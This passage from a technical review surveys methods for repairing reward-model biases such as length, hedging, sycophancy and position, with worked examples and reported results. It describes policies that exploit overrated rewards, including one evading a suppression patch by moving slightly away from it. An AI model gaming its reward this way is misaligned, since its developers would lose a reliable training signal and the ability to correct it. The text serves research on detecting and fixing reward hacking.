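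A preference between two trajectories does not determine which reward was wrong. Suppose the original formula gives blocking the ramp 10 points and normal driving 6, and the judge prefers normal driving. Raising normal driving by 5 would fix the ranking, and so would lowering blocking by 5. PBRR favours the second repair through its loss:

loss = preference loss + λ₁ · A + λ₂ · B

The preference loss is the Bradley-Terry loss for the repaired reward. A is the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over pairs that the original formula ranked correctly, where g(τ) is the total correction along trajectory τ. B is the average of g(τ)² for the preferred trajectory in all the other pairs. In the traffic example, raising the score for normal driving by 5 adds 25λ₂ to the loss, while lowering the score for blocking by 5 adds nothing. The correction therefore concentrates on behaviour that the formula overrated,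 and it stays small where the formula's ranking already matched the judge's. The weights on A and B shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so later evidence can still override this tendency.

These terms discourage unnecessary changes without forbidding them. Because they apply to totals, the correction could also add five points to one step of a trajectory and remove five from another without penalty.

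Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the known true reward to simulate the judge and ran each experiment three times. A round used 361 comparisons in the traffic and gardening tasks, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. After two rounds, PBRR outperformed every alternative in three tasks and tied with the best in traffic. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and other ways of correcting the same formula. By the end, PBRR matched or beat all of them in every task, and its policies were better than the reference policies. The paper plots the results, so the size of the advantage is hard to state exactly.

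Both parts of the method mattered. PBRR was less stable and performed worse in all four tasks when it used only the ordinary preference loss. In the garden task, the reference policy visited only three tomatoes. Since the judge usually preferred the reference policy's trajectories early on, the ordinary loss kept raising the reward for those three, and the trained policy ignored the others. The competing repair methods were still less efficient than PBRR when they used its loss, except in the traffic task.

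The reference policy does not have to be good. A randomly initialised one worked about as well, which makes the method easier to apply. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and noiseless judgements of a particular kind, the repaired reward leads to a policy at least as good as the reference, but this guarantee is very weak if the reference acts at random.

The PBRR paper also describes how repair can stop too early. Suppose four options have original rewards A = 4, B = 3, C = 1 and D = 2, and true rewards A = 0, B = 2, C = 1 and D = 3. The reference policy always picks C. The trained policy first picks A, but the judge prefers C, so PBRR lowers A's reward and the policy moves to B. The judge prefers B to C, which matches the original rewards, so the correction stops. The trained policy never tries D, the best option, because the original rewards underrate it. PBRR's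 full algorithm can search for more informative comparisons in such cases, but the experiments left this search out because it was impractical in these tasks.

Policies trained from scratch on the repaired rewards did well. When training continued past the length used during repair, they stayed as good or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but in the insulin task much longer training eventually made them worse. The comparisons had covered only the behaviour that shorter training produced, so the repair held only up to a certain amount of optimisation.

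PBRR's loss suits rewards that are too high, so it may work less well on a learned reward model that scores some answers too low. In the garden, when the original formula undervalued three of the nine tomatoes, PBRR needed more comparisons but still came close to the best possible policy. The penalty on hedged answers that Fein and colleagues found also makes rewards too low. If a hedged right answer scored below an unhedged wrong one, PBRR would at first lower the wrong answer's score and leave the hedged answer's score unchanged. That would correct the pair, but hedged answers would stay underrated against everything else.

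### Suppressing the reward near a known fault

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, correct a learned reward. Their policies move simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and the reward model learns from demonstrations of good movement. The model consists of one to four small neural networks, called experts, that compress the robot's state into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. States that the experts reconstruct well earn a reward near 1, on the assumption that they resemble the demonstrations. But some states reconstruct well even though the demonstrations contain nothing like them, so a robot that should walk might earn reward for standing still in an odd pose.

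The reward model stays frozen. A search program samples states, looking more closely around earlier finds, and a separate check decides which highly rewarded states should earn less. In the main experiments, the check flags a state if any measurement, such as a joint's speed, lies outside the range in the demonstrations. Malomgré and Simoens stress that such a state is not necessarily unsafe or wrongly rewarded. A simulator or a person could do the check instead, but Malomgré and Simoens did not test this.

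Each accepted finding becomes a patch record with six entries: the expert e it belongs to, a centre c, a width σ called the bandwidth, a strength η, the type of patch, and a note of where the finding came from. The centre is the compressed version of the faulty state, so the patch also covers states that the expert represents in a similar way. All the patches together form a suppression field:

S(s) = min(1, Σₑ αₑ(s) Σⱼ ηⱼ exp(−‖zₑ(s) − cⱼ‖² / (2σⱼ²)))

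r_patched(s) = r(s) − λ S(s), limited to the range from 0 to the maximum reward

Here zₑ(s) is expert e's compressed version of state s, αₑ(s) is the weight the model gives that expert, and the inner sum runs over that expert's patches. The constant λ sets how much reward full suppression removes.

For example, a single patch might have strength 0.8, with one expert of weight 1, λ = 1 and an original reward of 0.9. At the centre, the exponential is 1, so the patch removes 0.8 and leaves 0.10. One bandwidth away, the exponential is 0.61, so the patch removes 0.49 and leaves about 0.41. The reward is about 0.79 at two bandwidths and about 0.89 at three. A second identical patch at the same centre would bring the sum to 1.6, which the cap reduces to 1, and the reward there would be zero.

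The example also shows that a policy could get around a patch by moving just three bandwidths from the centre, where it would recover nearly all the original reward. If the behaviour there is just as bad, the patch has only moved the fault a short distance. The search is meant to prevent this by looking near the faults it has already found until it stops making progress, but it samples states itself and does not train a policy to find out which states optimisation would reach.

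Before accepting a patch, Malomgré and Simoens run a regression check, named after the software practice of testing that a repair has not broken something else. They calculate the new suppression at every state in the demonstrations. In the main protocol, no demonstration state may lose any reward. If one does, they narrow the patch and check again. They reject the patch if it still fails at its minimum width.

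Taken literally, that rule would reject every patch, because the exponential never reaches zero. The implementation sets it to zero once it falls below 0.001, which happens 3.72 bandwidths from the centre, so a patch passes if every demonstration state lies at least that far away. One setting allows bandwidths from 0.2 to 2.5, so it cannot patch a fault within about 0.74 units of a demonstration. The check therefore leaves in place the most deceptive faults, which the model can barely distinguish from good behaviour. Otherwise it appears to work as intended, since a set of 922 patches for Ant, a four-legged robot, caused no measurable suppression on the demonstration data.

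In the main test, the policy received the task's own reward plus the learned one. The table gives the average return over five training runs, measured by the task's own reward. "Direct rule" withholds the learned reward in every out-of-range state during training and uses no patches.

| Task | Task reward only | Unpatched model added | Patched model added | Direct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 78 | 342 | 341 | 352 |
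| Hopper | 3,459 | 3,540 | 3,544 | 3,349 |
| Walker2d | 4,353 | 4,146 | 4,535 | 3,052 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,125 | 10,646 | 11,091 | 9,711 |
| Ant | 2,807 | 3,974 | 4,816 | 2,687 |

Patching raised the average noticeably in three tasks, all with imperfect demonstrations, and made almost no difference in the other two. Each of the three gains is smaller than the standard deviation between unpatched runs, which was 1,099 for Ant. The direct rule did worse than no rule in four tasks, which suggests that the rewards for many out-of-range states are correct. Local patches may have helped partly because they didn't change the rewards for most of those states.

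The result is also weaker because Malomgré and Simoens built several versions of the patches and reported the best for each task. In a separate comparison of five settings for how strictly to patch, every setting did worse on average than the unpatched model in both Ant and HalfCheetah. Other versions scored between 3,647 and 5,086 in Ant, depending on how far outside the demonstrated range a state had to be before it counted as a fault. A developer who did not know the true reward would have had no way to tell which version was best.

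In Swimmer, one version of the patches treated every state just outside the demonstrated range as a fault, which reduced the return from 342 to 36, less than the policy achieved without any learned reward. Malomgré and Simoens explain that too many states near the edge of the range lost their reward, leaving the policy with too little guidance. Every strictness setting they list requires that no demonstration state lose reward, so this regression check apparently did not prevent the collapse. The check covers only demonstration states, but a policy that is still learning has to pass through states that no expert visits.

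The patches can also add new requirements. In a simulation of eight four-legged robots sharing a corridor, patches that discouraged the robots from coming too close to one another reduced collisions from 1.90 to 0.27 per robot. At an equal collision rate of 0.90, the patched robots completed more of their task (3.83 on the paper's measure) than robots under a strict rule checked at every step (3.03), but only slightly more than robots under a graded version of the rule (3.63).

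The results were much weaker in a version of Ant where the new limits on speed, tilt and hip movement conflicted with both the demonstrations and the task. Patches reduced the share of steps that broke a limit only from 88.4% to 80.2%, although the return rose from 2.89 to 5.22. Checking the limits directly brought violations below 2%, but the return was 1.72 or less. Most of these runs stopped about halfway through the planned training, so the figures are provisional.

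A related analysis shows why the patches had so little effect. In it, 1,063 patches aimed at demonstration states that broke a limit left acceptable states unchanged, as intended, but reduced the score by more than 0.1 for only 21.4% of the offending states. The patches were accurate but too few, and the task's own reward outweighed what they took away. Using more would require little extra computation, since a lookup method finds the relevant patches without checking them all. With 100,000 patches, this method cut the time to score 1,000 states from 1,420 milliseconds to 6. The difficult part is finding and verifying enough faults to patch.

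### Knowing the property or knowing the mistakes

Length calibration requires a developer to name the property, measure it and decide that it should not affect the reward. A few hundred scored answers are then enough to correct the score on every topic, including topics nobody has audited. Regional corrections don't require the developer to name the fault, because a judge can prefer one trajectory to another, or a checker can reject a state, without explaining what the bad cases have in common. The developer does need a supply of these verdicts and a standard of acceptable behaviour, either demonstrations to protect or a second policy for comparison.

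The corrections also differ in what they leave unchanged. Length calibration preserves the gap between any two answers of the same length but can alter every other gap. A suppression patch changes nothing beyond 3.72 bandwidths and is the only one of the three with a definite boundary. PBRR's penalties keep its correction small on trajectories that the formula ranked correctly, but its neural network can still change the reward for states that no comparison covered.

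These differences matter for biases that change direction, as when a reward model overrates bullet points in technical answers but underrates them in letters of condolence. A regression on the number of bullet points might find no overall trend and so correct nothing. A regional correction could treat the technical answers separately, but suppression patches could not fix the scores of the letters because they can only lower a reward.

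A bias such as a preference for padding would be hard to correct with local patches if the model groups answers by topic. Padded answers occur on every subject, so they would be scattered across the model's internal representation, and covering them would take a very large number of patches. Malomgré and Simoens tested only one kind of reward model and say they have not established whether the method transfers to others. For a language-model reward, its success would depend on whether the bad answers lie close together in that representation.

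The corrections also respond differently when the policy changes. PBRR trains a new policy after each repair and collects comparisons of its behaviour, which can reveal when optimisation moves from one overrated behaviour to another, as it did from A to B in the four-option example. Huang and colleagues scored one fixed set of answers and trained on it once. A policy that kept learning could start writing answers longer than any in that set, where the fitted curve has no data, or exploit another feature that the corrected score still overrates. Their experiments measured length, win rates and benchmark accuracy, which would not directly show either change.

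## Removing a bias from the model's internal representation

The corrections in the previous section change a reward model's score. A developer with access to the model's weights can also change the internal state from which the model calculates that score. If a bias, such as a preference for padding, has its own direction in that state, the developer can remove that direction and leave the rest alone.

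### The hidden state and the reward head

By the time a language model has processed the last token of an answer, it has condensed the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, typically between one and six thousand of them. This list is the hidden state, h. The reward head, a reward model's final linear layer, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

r = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

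The hidden state is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions in this space, so that texts with more of the property lie further along. Fein and colleagues estimate the direction of a suspected bias with a difference of means. They collect hidden states for answers with the property (h⁺) and without it (h⁻), average each group, and subtract:

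p = (mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻), rescaled to length 1

For length, the two groups were padded and concise versions of the same correct solutions. For doubt, they were the same answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front. The resulting direction p is a linear probe. To patch the model, they subtract from every new hidden state its component along p:

h_new = h − α (p · h) p

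The constant α sets the strength of the removal. At α = 1, nothing remains along p, and the operation is a null-space projection. To remove several directions, the method first makes them perpendicular to one another so that no shared part is subtracted twice.

Suppose an answer has a hidden state of two numbers, h = (3, 4), the bias direction is p = (1, 0), and the head weights are w = (0.5, 1). The score is 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 5.5. The projection subtracts (3, 0), which leaves (0, 4) and a score of 4.0. A less padded answer with the state (1, 4.5) scores 5.0 before the projection and 4.5 after it, so it moves from second place to first.

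Editing the head would have the same effect. Removing the component of w along p gives (0, 1), and the first answer again scores 4.0. With a linear head, the two edits give the same score for every answer, so a developer can change the weights once and then run the model as usual.

The averages of the two groups differ only along p, so projecting out p at full strength guarantees that a linear head gives both groups the same average score on the answers used to build the probe. This holds however the model represents padding, so it is not evidence that padding occupies a single direction. Better evidence comes from testing new questions and from checking whether the projection changed judgements it should not have affected.

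### What the projection corrected

The table repeats the main audit results for length and doubt and adds the results after projection. All values are percentages except those in the last column, which are in percentage points.

| Reward model | Right solution beats wrong one, concise | Right solution beats wrong one, padded | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 | 9.4 → −3.6 |
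| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 | 27.1 → 0.8 |

Padding lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy by 25 points before the projection and by about 6 after it. The projection did not reduce its accuracy on concise solutions. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the improvement was too small to be statistically significant. DeBERTa stopped favouring long solutions, but the projection gave it no better basis for choosing, and it then chose the right solution less than half the time at either length.

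The results for doubt are more impressive. Before the projection, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version of a right answer above the hedged one on 99.7% of the MMLU questions it got right and 98.6% of those it got wrong. Afterwards the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%. The penalty on doubt had masked a useful signal about when doubt was appropriate. In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, the patched models tended to score the plain version higher on questions they got right, and in 18 of the 20 they tended to score the hedged version higher on questions they got wrong.

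The doubt probe also had an effect beyond the phrase used to build it. On RewardBench 2, it changed which of two answers scored higher in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers 3.3 out of 10 for expressed uncertainty, against 2.4 for the ones they replaced. This confirms that the probe responds to doubt in ordinary text, but it doesn't show that the newly preferred answers were better.

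The correction for position bias was weaker. Fein and colleagues moved the right answer among options A to D and measured the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions. On GSM8K, the standard deviation fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa, but it fell by less than three points for three of the newer models and did not fall for the fourth.

Removing the directions for confidence labels produced both the largest improvement and the clearest damage. At full strength, removing the directions for "low", "medium" and "high" raised the correlation between the best-scoring label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, the best result of any model. It lowered the correlation from 0.27 to 0.10 for AllenAI-Llama-8B and from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. At half strength, the correlation rose to 0.33 for AllenAI-Llama-8B and did not change from its original value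 for Skywork-Llama-8B. At one and a half times full strength, the correlation was close to zero for every model.

Fein and colleagues attribute the damage to the two Llama-based models being better calibrated at the start. These models' preference for the "high" label was partly justified, and the projection removed the justified part along with the bias. The right strength for the projection therefore depends on how much of a preference is justified, and a developer needs questions with known answers to find it.

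### Side effects and best-of-N

The five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any projection and between 69.3% and 70.1% afterwards, depending on which directions were removed. Fein and colleagues describe the patched models as non-inferior because a statistical test ruled out an average drop of five points or more. They chose five points because it roughly matches the spread among the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard. That standard is too generous for a correction meant to leave other judgements unchanged, because a patch could push the best model down to fifth place and still pass.

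The measured drops in accuracy are more reassuring than the test. Among the newer models, most drops were below one percentage point. The largest was 1.9 points, for AllenAI-Llama-8B after its length direction was removed. Its error rate rose from 20.2% to 22.1%, which is nearly a tenth more mistakes.

Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in the size of score gaps. For one of the Skywork models, removing the doubt direction shrank the average gap between preferred and rejected answers from 20.2 points to 5.2. If every gap shrank in that proportion, the optimal policy would change as if the developer had nearly quadrupled β, the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. Fein and colleagues interpret narrower gaps as a sign that the edit removed undeserved points. But a developer who kept β fixed would also be optimising much less strongly, and could mistake the effects of weaker optimisation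 for those of a better reward.

The test closest to actual use was best-of-N, in which a small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt. For the open-ended prompts of AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues built a new length probe from the two longest and two shortest answers to each of 293 other prompts. These answers differ in more than padding, so the probe may also contain whatever else makes natural answers longer.

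Among answers to the same prompt, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Huang and colleagues' regression left this correlation at about 0.12, although it cut the correlation across all prompts pooled from 0.32 to 0.04. This weakness is to be expected, because the regression pools answers to different prompts.

The selected answers improved less than the correlations did. On AlpacaEval, answers chosen with the patch had length-adjusted win rates of 51–54% against those chosen without it for four of the five reward models. For the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, the win rate was 46%, significantly worse than no patch. On GSM8K, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The patch changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 points for any of the newer models. Their scores already barely depended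 on length among these answers, so the patch had little to correct.

### Biases that resist a linear fix

Fein and colleagues sort biases by whether removing a direction from the model's internal representation corrects them. They class length, expressed doubt and position as low-complexity biases, and agreement with the user and sensitivity to model style as high-complexity ones.

To remove the bias towards agreeing with the user, they built a probe from prompts in which the user suggests an answer, grouping the replies by whether they agreed. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model sided with the user before and after the projection, as a simple average of the four datasets. The user suggests wrong answers to questions that the model gets right unaided, and right answers to questions that it gets wrong.

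| Reward model | Sides with a wrong user | Sides with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 67 → 64 | 44 → 29 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46 → 35 | 47 → 26 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26 → 18 | 44 → 26 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52 → 50 | 82 → 28 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29 → 24 | 39 → 26 |

Every model lost more deserved agreement than undeserved agreement. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 54 points of the first kind and only 2 of the second.

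Suppose the first number in the two-number example now measures agreement. A reply that agrees with the user has a 3 there whether the user is right or wrong, so the projection takes 1.5 points from it in both cases. Taking points only when the user is wrong would require another direction that separates the two cases. Fein and colleagues looked for one by training linear classifiers on the hidden states. The classifiers ranked a random example of one kind above a random example of the other with a probability between 0.49 and 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

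This is unsurprising, since a reward model that could reliably detect users' errors would hardly need the patch. When the model cannot determine the answer, the user's suggestion is evidence, so agreement should earn some reward. A fixed direction cannot adjust that amount to the user's reliability.

The same classifiers separated padded from concise solutions with scores of 0.84 to 1.00. After one direction was removed, new classifiers scored 0.51 to 0.77. For doubt, scores fell from 0.81–1.00 to 0.56 or less. Fein and colleagues take this as independent evidence for their two classes, but the comparison is uneven because the classifiers had to detect whether padding or doubt was present, whereas for agreement they had to distinguish deserved from undeserved cases. A model could represent agreement itself along a single clean direction and still fail that test.

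Model style does not fit the pattern well either. Its separability started at 0.66 to 0.85 and fell to between 0.53 and 0.62 after one removal, a drop as complete as the one for length. Position, supposedly one of the easy biases, started below 0.66 in two models. The stronger argument against a linear fix for style is that familiar phrasing is mixed up with content and its effect varies by prompt, so no single subtraction would suit every case. Whether projection works on a bias seems to depend less on how many directions the bias occupies than on whether those directions also carry something that deserves reward. That would also explain why removing the confidence labels damaged the better-calibrated models.

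### Editing the reward head

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) applies similar algebra to the head and to several patterns at once. They test it on their own benchmark, RewardHackBench, which contains 1,203 pairs, each with a sound answer and a flawed one, and covers 13 kinds of flaw. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and sound answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each sound answer to add one flaw while keeping almost the same length, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The flaws include invented court cases, a missing element of a legal test, and the removal of caveats such as "likely". The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark of instruction following.

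Eight public reward models preferred the sound answer in 68% to 84% of pairs, but did much worse on particular flaws. When the flaw was a missing caveat, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B chose the sound answer only 21% of the time. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B chose it 71% of the time, although it usually scored a plain answer above a hedged one in Fein and colleagues' audit. The penalty for doubt evidently depends on how an answer expresses it, so a probe built from one stock phrase may miss other forms.

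For each reward model, Liu and colleagues pick the three or four legal and professional flaws that it handles worst. Each has about 20 training pairs. They keep the pairs in which the flawed answer scored higher, subtract the sound answer's hidden state from the flawed answer's, and average the differences to get a direction for that flaw. The directions overlap, so a standard decomposition turns them into perpendicular ones that span the same space. If P is the projection onto that space, the new head is

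w_new = w − α P w

The edit requires no training and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In the two-number example, α = 1 turns the head (0.5, 1) into (0, 1). At α = 1.25, the head becomes (−0.125, 1), so the feature that used to raise the score now lowers it.

Liu and colleagues chose a strength α above 1 for all eight models, from 1.10 to 2.50. They had to because, under the formula, the flawed and sound answers in the pairs used to derive each direction score the same on average at α = 1, and only a higher value puts the sound answers ahead. If the flawed answers led by one point on average before the patch, they trail by a quarter of a point at α = 1.25 and by one and a half points at α = 2.5. The patch therefore replaces a bonus with a penalty, much like training on one-sided rewritten pairs. This is harmless for invented court cases but riskier for a feature such as legal phrasing,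 which good answers also contain.

For comparison, they fine-tuned each model on the same 157 training pairs mixed with five times as many ordinary ones. The table gives the simple average of per cent accuracy over the eight models. RM-Bench is a separate benchmark covering chat, code, mathematics and safety, and its figures are for the hard set.

| Version | Targeted flaws | Other flaws | RM-Bench, hard |
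|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3 | 79.9 | 56.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 69.6 | 82.1 | 57.0 |
| HARVE | 86.2 | 80.9 | 61.7 |

HARVE did far better than fine-tuning on the flaws it targeted. The gain in the table is 24 points, although Liu and colleagues give 21.1 in their text. But the fine-tuning was light and left several models almost unchanged, so a longer run might have narrowed the difference. Fine-tuning did slightly better on the other flaws, where HARVE lowered accuracy for three of the eight models by up to 1.9 points, although Liu and colleagues write that it improved all eight.

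The RM-Bench result is encouraging but not fully independent, because Liu and colleagues took RM-Bench performance into account when choosing the strength. The gains were also uneven, with RM-Mistral-7B improving by 20.7 points and the other seven models by about 3 on average. Some side effects within the benchmark were substantial. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 32% to 64% on chat but fell from 36% to 29% on mathematics. The directions came entirely from questions about law, policy and compliance.

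### One direction or several

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward hacking occupies several directions that work together. To test this, they estimated a general style direction by comparing long and short answers that were all sound. It overlapped moderately with the flaw directions, with an average cosine of 0.40 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). Removing only the style direction lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average. Removing only the non-style part of the flaw directions raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the full flaw directions raised it by 16.7.

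This shows that a general correction for style would not have been enough, but it is weaker evidence that the two parts interact. Suppose a flawed answer leads by one point, with 0.6 points from style, 0.6 from the specific flaw, and a deficit of 0.2 on everything else. Removing either part alone leaves the flawed answer ahead, while removing both puts it behind. Accuracy changes only when the lead changes sign, so the combined edit can flip many more pairs than the separate edits do in total, even if their effects on the score are additive.

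The number of directions is also partly a result of the design, since three or four target flaws give three or four directions unless some coincide exactly. Four of the 31 directions are each based on only three pairs, which is very little data for a space of thousands of dimensions.

A further check compared directions built from all training pairs with those built only from pairs that the model got wrong. The directions from wrong pairs aligned better with the reward head, with an average cosine of 0.24 against −0.05. But a pair counts as wrong exactly when the difference between its hidden states points the same way as the head, so selecting those pairs guarantees a positive value. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use the edited models for best-of-N selection or to train a policy.

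*BiasReducer* (2026) estimates its directions from ordinary answers by measuring how the hidden state varies with the strength of an attribute. If C is the covariance between the two, the score's covariance with the attribute is w · C. Removing the head's component along C makes this zero, so the score no longer rises or falls linearly with the attribute. A separate constant for each attribute sets the size of the edit. Ordinary answers are easier to collect than matched pairs, but as with length regression, the correction also removes deserved points if answers with the attribute tend to be better.

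### Training on a representation that leaves the bias out

Removing directions from a finished model does not guarantee that the bias is removed for answers unlike those used to train the probe. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) seek such a guarantee by learning a new representation of the text and training a reward model only on the part free of the bias. They assume that hidden variables generate each text and that the developer has a label S for the suspect property, such as the answer's length. They treat the variables that depend on S as spurious and those independent of S as free of bias.

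Their first theorem states that a model can recover the bias-free variables, up to a reversible relabelling, if every event that involves the spurious variables becomes more or less likely as S changes. Two values of S can be enough, for example texts with and without a certain phrase. The theorem also assumes that the text determines the hidden variables exactly and that the learned model matches the true distribution of the data.

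This approach could in principle handle properties that a linear probe cannot detect because, unlike a projection, it does not require the bias to lie along a straight line. But its definition of bias-free is strict. If longer answers tend to be more complete, completeness depends on length and is classed as spurious, so a reward model trained on the remainder would ignore it. The theorem guarantees independence from the label, which is desirable only if nothing valuable varies with the label.

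The practical method, CARD, first trains an autoencoder to compress each text into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the text from them. An added penalty discourages one part of the list from carrying information about S. A small network then learns a reward from that part alone, using the Bradley-Terry loss. On artificial data with known hidden variables, CARD recovered those variables with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect.

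Ng and colleagues also planted two biases in text. In one dataset, the preferred answer usually began with "Yes, you are right", and in the other, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. They then weakened or reversed these patterns in the test data. In the worst case, CARD was 63% accurate on the first task and 60% on the second, compared with 47% and 31% for an ordinary reward model built on the same base model. Guessing scored 49% on both, so CARD resisted the planted patterns but was only 14 and 11 points more accurate than guessing.

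Much of the gain on the shoe reviews may come from the compression itself, since a reward model trained on the autoencoder's whole list, including the spurious part, already reached 55%. Leaving out the spurious part had a clearer effect on a direct measure of bias, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15. The sycophancy task was also much easier than the one Fein and colleagues failed to solve, because it involved a single fixed phrase, which a model can recognise without knowing whether the user is right.

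A second theorem covers the case in which nobody has named the bias, so there is no label S. In this theorem, each rater's judgement is a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables. If the raters and their weights vary enough, a model can recover the variables that all the raters use. These are the bias-free variables if every rater responds to everything that matters and no spurious variable influences all the raters. Ng and colleagues point out that both conditions are necessary. If one rater in five is indifferent to flattery, the theorem offers a way to exclude it without naming it, although they did not test this case in their experiments. A rater who dislikes flattery would not be enough, because flattery would still influence all five. If all five reward flattery, their judgements give no way to distinguish it from a real virtue.

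## How fixing one bias can strengthen another

A patch can do exactly what its developer intended and still make the policy worse. Suppose a reward model scores answers by the formula

score = quality + 0.5 × length + 0.5 × confidence

where quality is the true reward, and length and confidence should not count. Answer A has quality 3, length 4 and confidence 0, so it scores 5.0. Answer B has quality 2, length 1 and confidence 4, so it scores 4.5. The better answer wins. A developer then notices the length bias and removes that term. A now scores 3 and B scores 4, so the worse and more confident answer wins. The weight on confidence is still 0.5, but A's points for length no longer offset B's points for confidence.

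Removing both terms would put A ahead again, by 3 to 2. Removing only the confidence term would also have kept A ahead, by 5.0 to 2.5. But the developer can't do either without knowing about the confidence bias.

### Why the other bias grows

To analyse bias substitution of this kind, Lamparth and colleagues start by measuring how much a score depends on each feature in a list, such as length and confidence. They find the weighted sum of the features that best fits the score on the audit data. The weights are the linear reliances:

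g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φ r]

Here Φ is the column of feature values for an answer, r is the score, and E is the average over the audit data. In the example, the reliance on length is 0.5. The single-feature correction subtracts the fitted contribution of one feature, φᵢ:

r_corrected(x, y) = r(x, y) − gᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

On the audit data, this sets reliance on that feature to zero and leaves reliance on every other feature unchanged. Length regression and projection are looser versions of the same idea.

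Even if the reliance on confidence stays the same, the policy's answers can become more confident. Lamparth and colleagues derive the change for a simplified case in which the features of the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the score pays a points per unit of length, and ρ is the correlation between length and confidence in those answers, removing the length term changes the optimal policy's average confidence by

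−ρ · a / β

When ρ = −0.5, longer answers tend to be less confident. With a = 0.5 and β = 1, the patch then raises average confidence by 0.25. If the score also adds 0.5 points per unit of confidence, the average doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. Before the patch, the reward for length kept the average down by favouring long answers, which were mostly less confident.

The true reward changes in the same way. If length has a correlation of 0.3 with quality, and the score adds one point per unit of quality, removing the length term lowers average quality from 1.15 to 1.00. The changes in quality and confidence both depend on correlations in the policy's own answers, which may differ from those in the audit data. If length and confidence are uncorrelated in the policy's answers, removing the length term leaves average confidence unchanged.

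Correcting one bias can also change how strongly the policy optimises everything else. Removing a term often narrows the spread of scores, which has the same effect as raising β. But the spread can widen if the term was partly cancelling others. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' examples, length correlates negatively with both confidence and quality, and removing it makes the typical size of a score about 26% larger. If β stays fixed, the policy then optimises harder for the remaining features, including the remaining biases.

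Earlier work on image classifiers, which Lamparth and colleagues cite, found that training a model not to use one shortcut can make it rely more on another. The single-feature correction leaves reliance on other features unchanged on the audit data, but the policy's response to the new score is enough to strengthen another bias. Retraining a reward model could change both the model's reliance on other features and the policy's response.

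### The possible outcomes

To classify a patch, Lamparth and colleagues compare the optimal policies for the original and patched scores. They check for changes in the true reward and in the average level of any other spurious feature.

| True reward | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
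| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

When a patch improves the policy, its side effects are easy to miss. They may still matter in the next round of training, which starts from the new policy. Overcorrection may happen because the correction is too large, in which case a smaller one would help, or because the feature carried useful information, in which case even a partial correction does harm.

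The result can also depend on the audit data used to build the correction. A simulated example used the same reward model and reference policy with two sets of audit answers. The model's score includes length + length², with length measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. This part of the score falls as very short answers get longer, then rises. When the audit answers averaged 1.5 standard deviations below the policy's average, the estimated reliance on length was −1.40, so the correction added points for length, and the true reward rose by 0.14. When the audit answers had average length, the estimate was 1.00, so the correction subtracted points for length, and the true reward fell by 0.10.

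These simulations show that every outcome is possible, but not how often each occurs. The definition of substitution is also odd because it counts a change in either direction. In the simulated case of harmful substitution, length and the other spurious feature were positively correlated, so the correction reduced both. The true reward fell because length was also correlated with quality. Most people would call this overcorrection, since no bias had become stronger. The classification also uses averages, so it would miss a patch that made half the answers more confident and the other half less so.

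### A length penalty during training

Lamparth and colleagues also looked for substitution in real training. Their policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model already trained to follow instructions, and their reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five in Fein and colleagues' audit. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt from UltraFeedback, and the training algorithm, GRPO, made answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Training lasted 600 steps with β = 0.02 and adjusted small matrices added to the policy instead of all its weights.

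They subtracted a length penalty from the reward model's score:

r_penalised = r − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

An answer 50 tokens longer than another therefore loses 2 points at λ = 4 and 4 points at λ = 8. Lamparth and colleagues trained four policies with different random seeds at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8.

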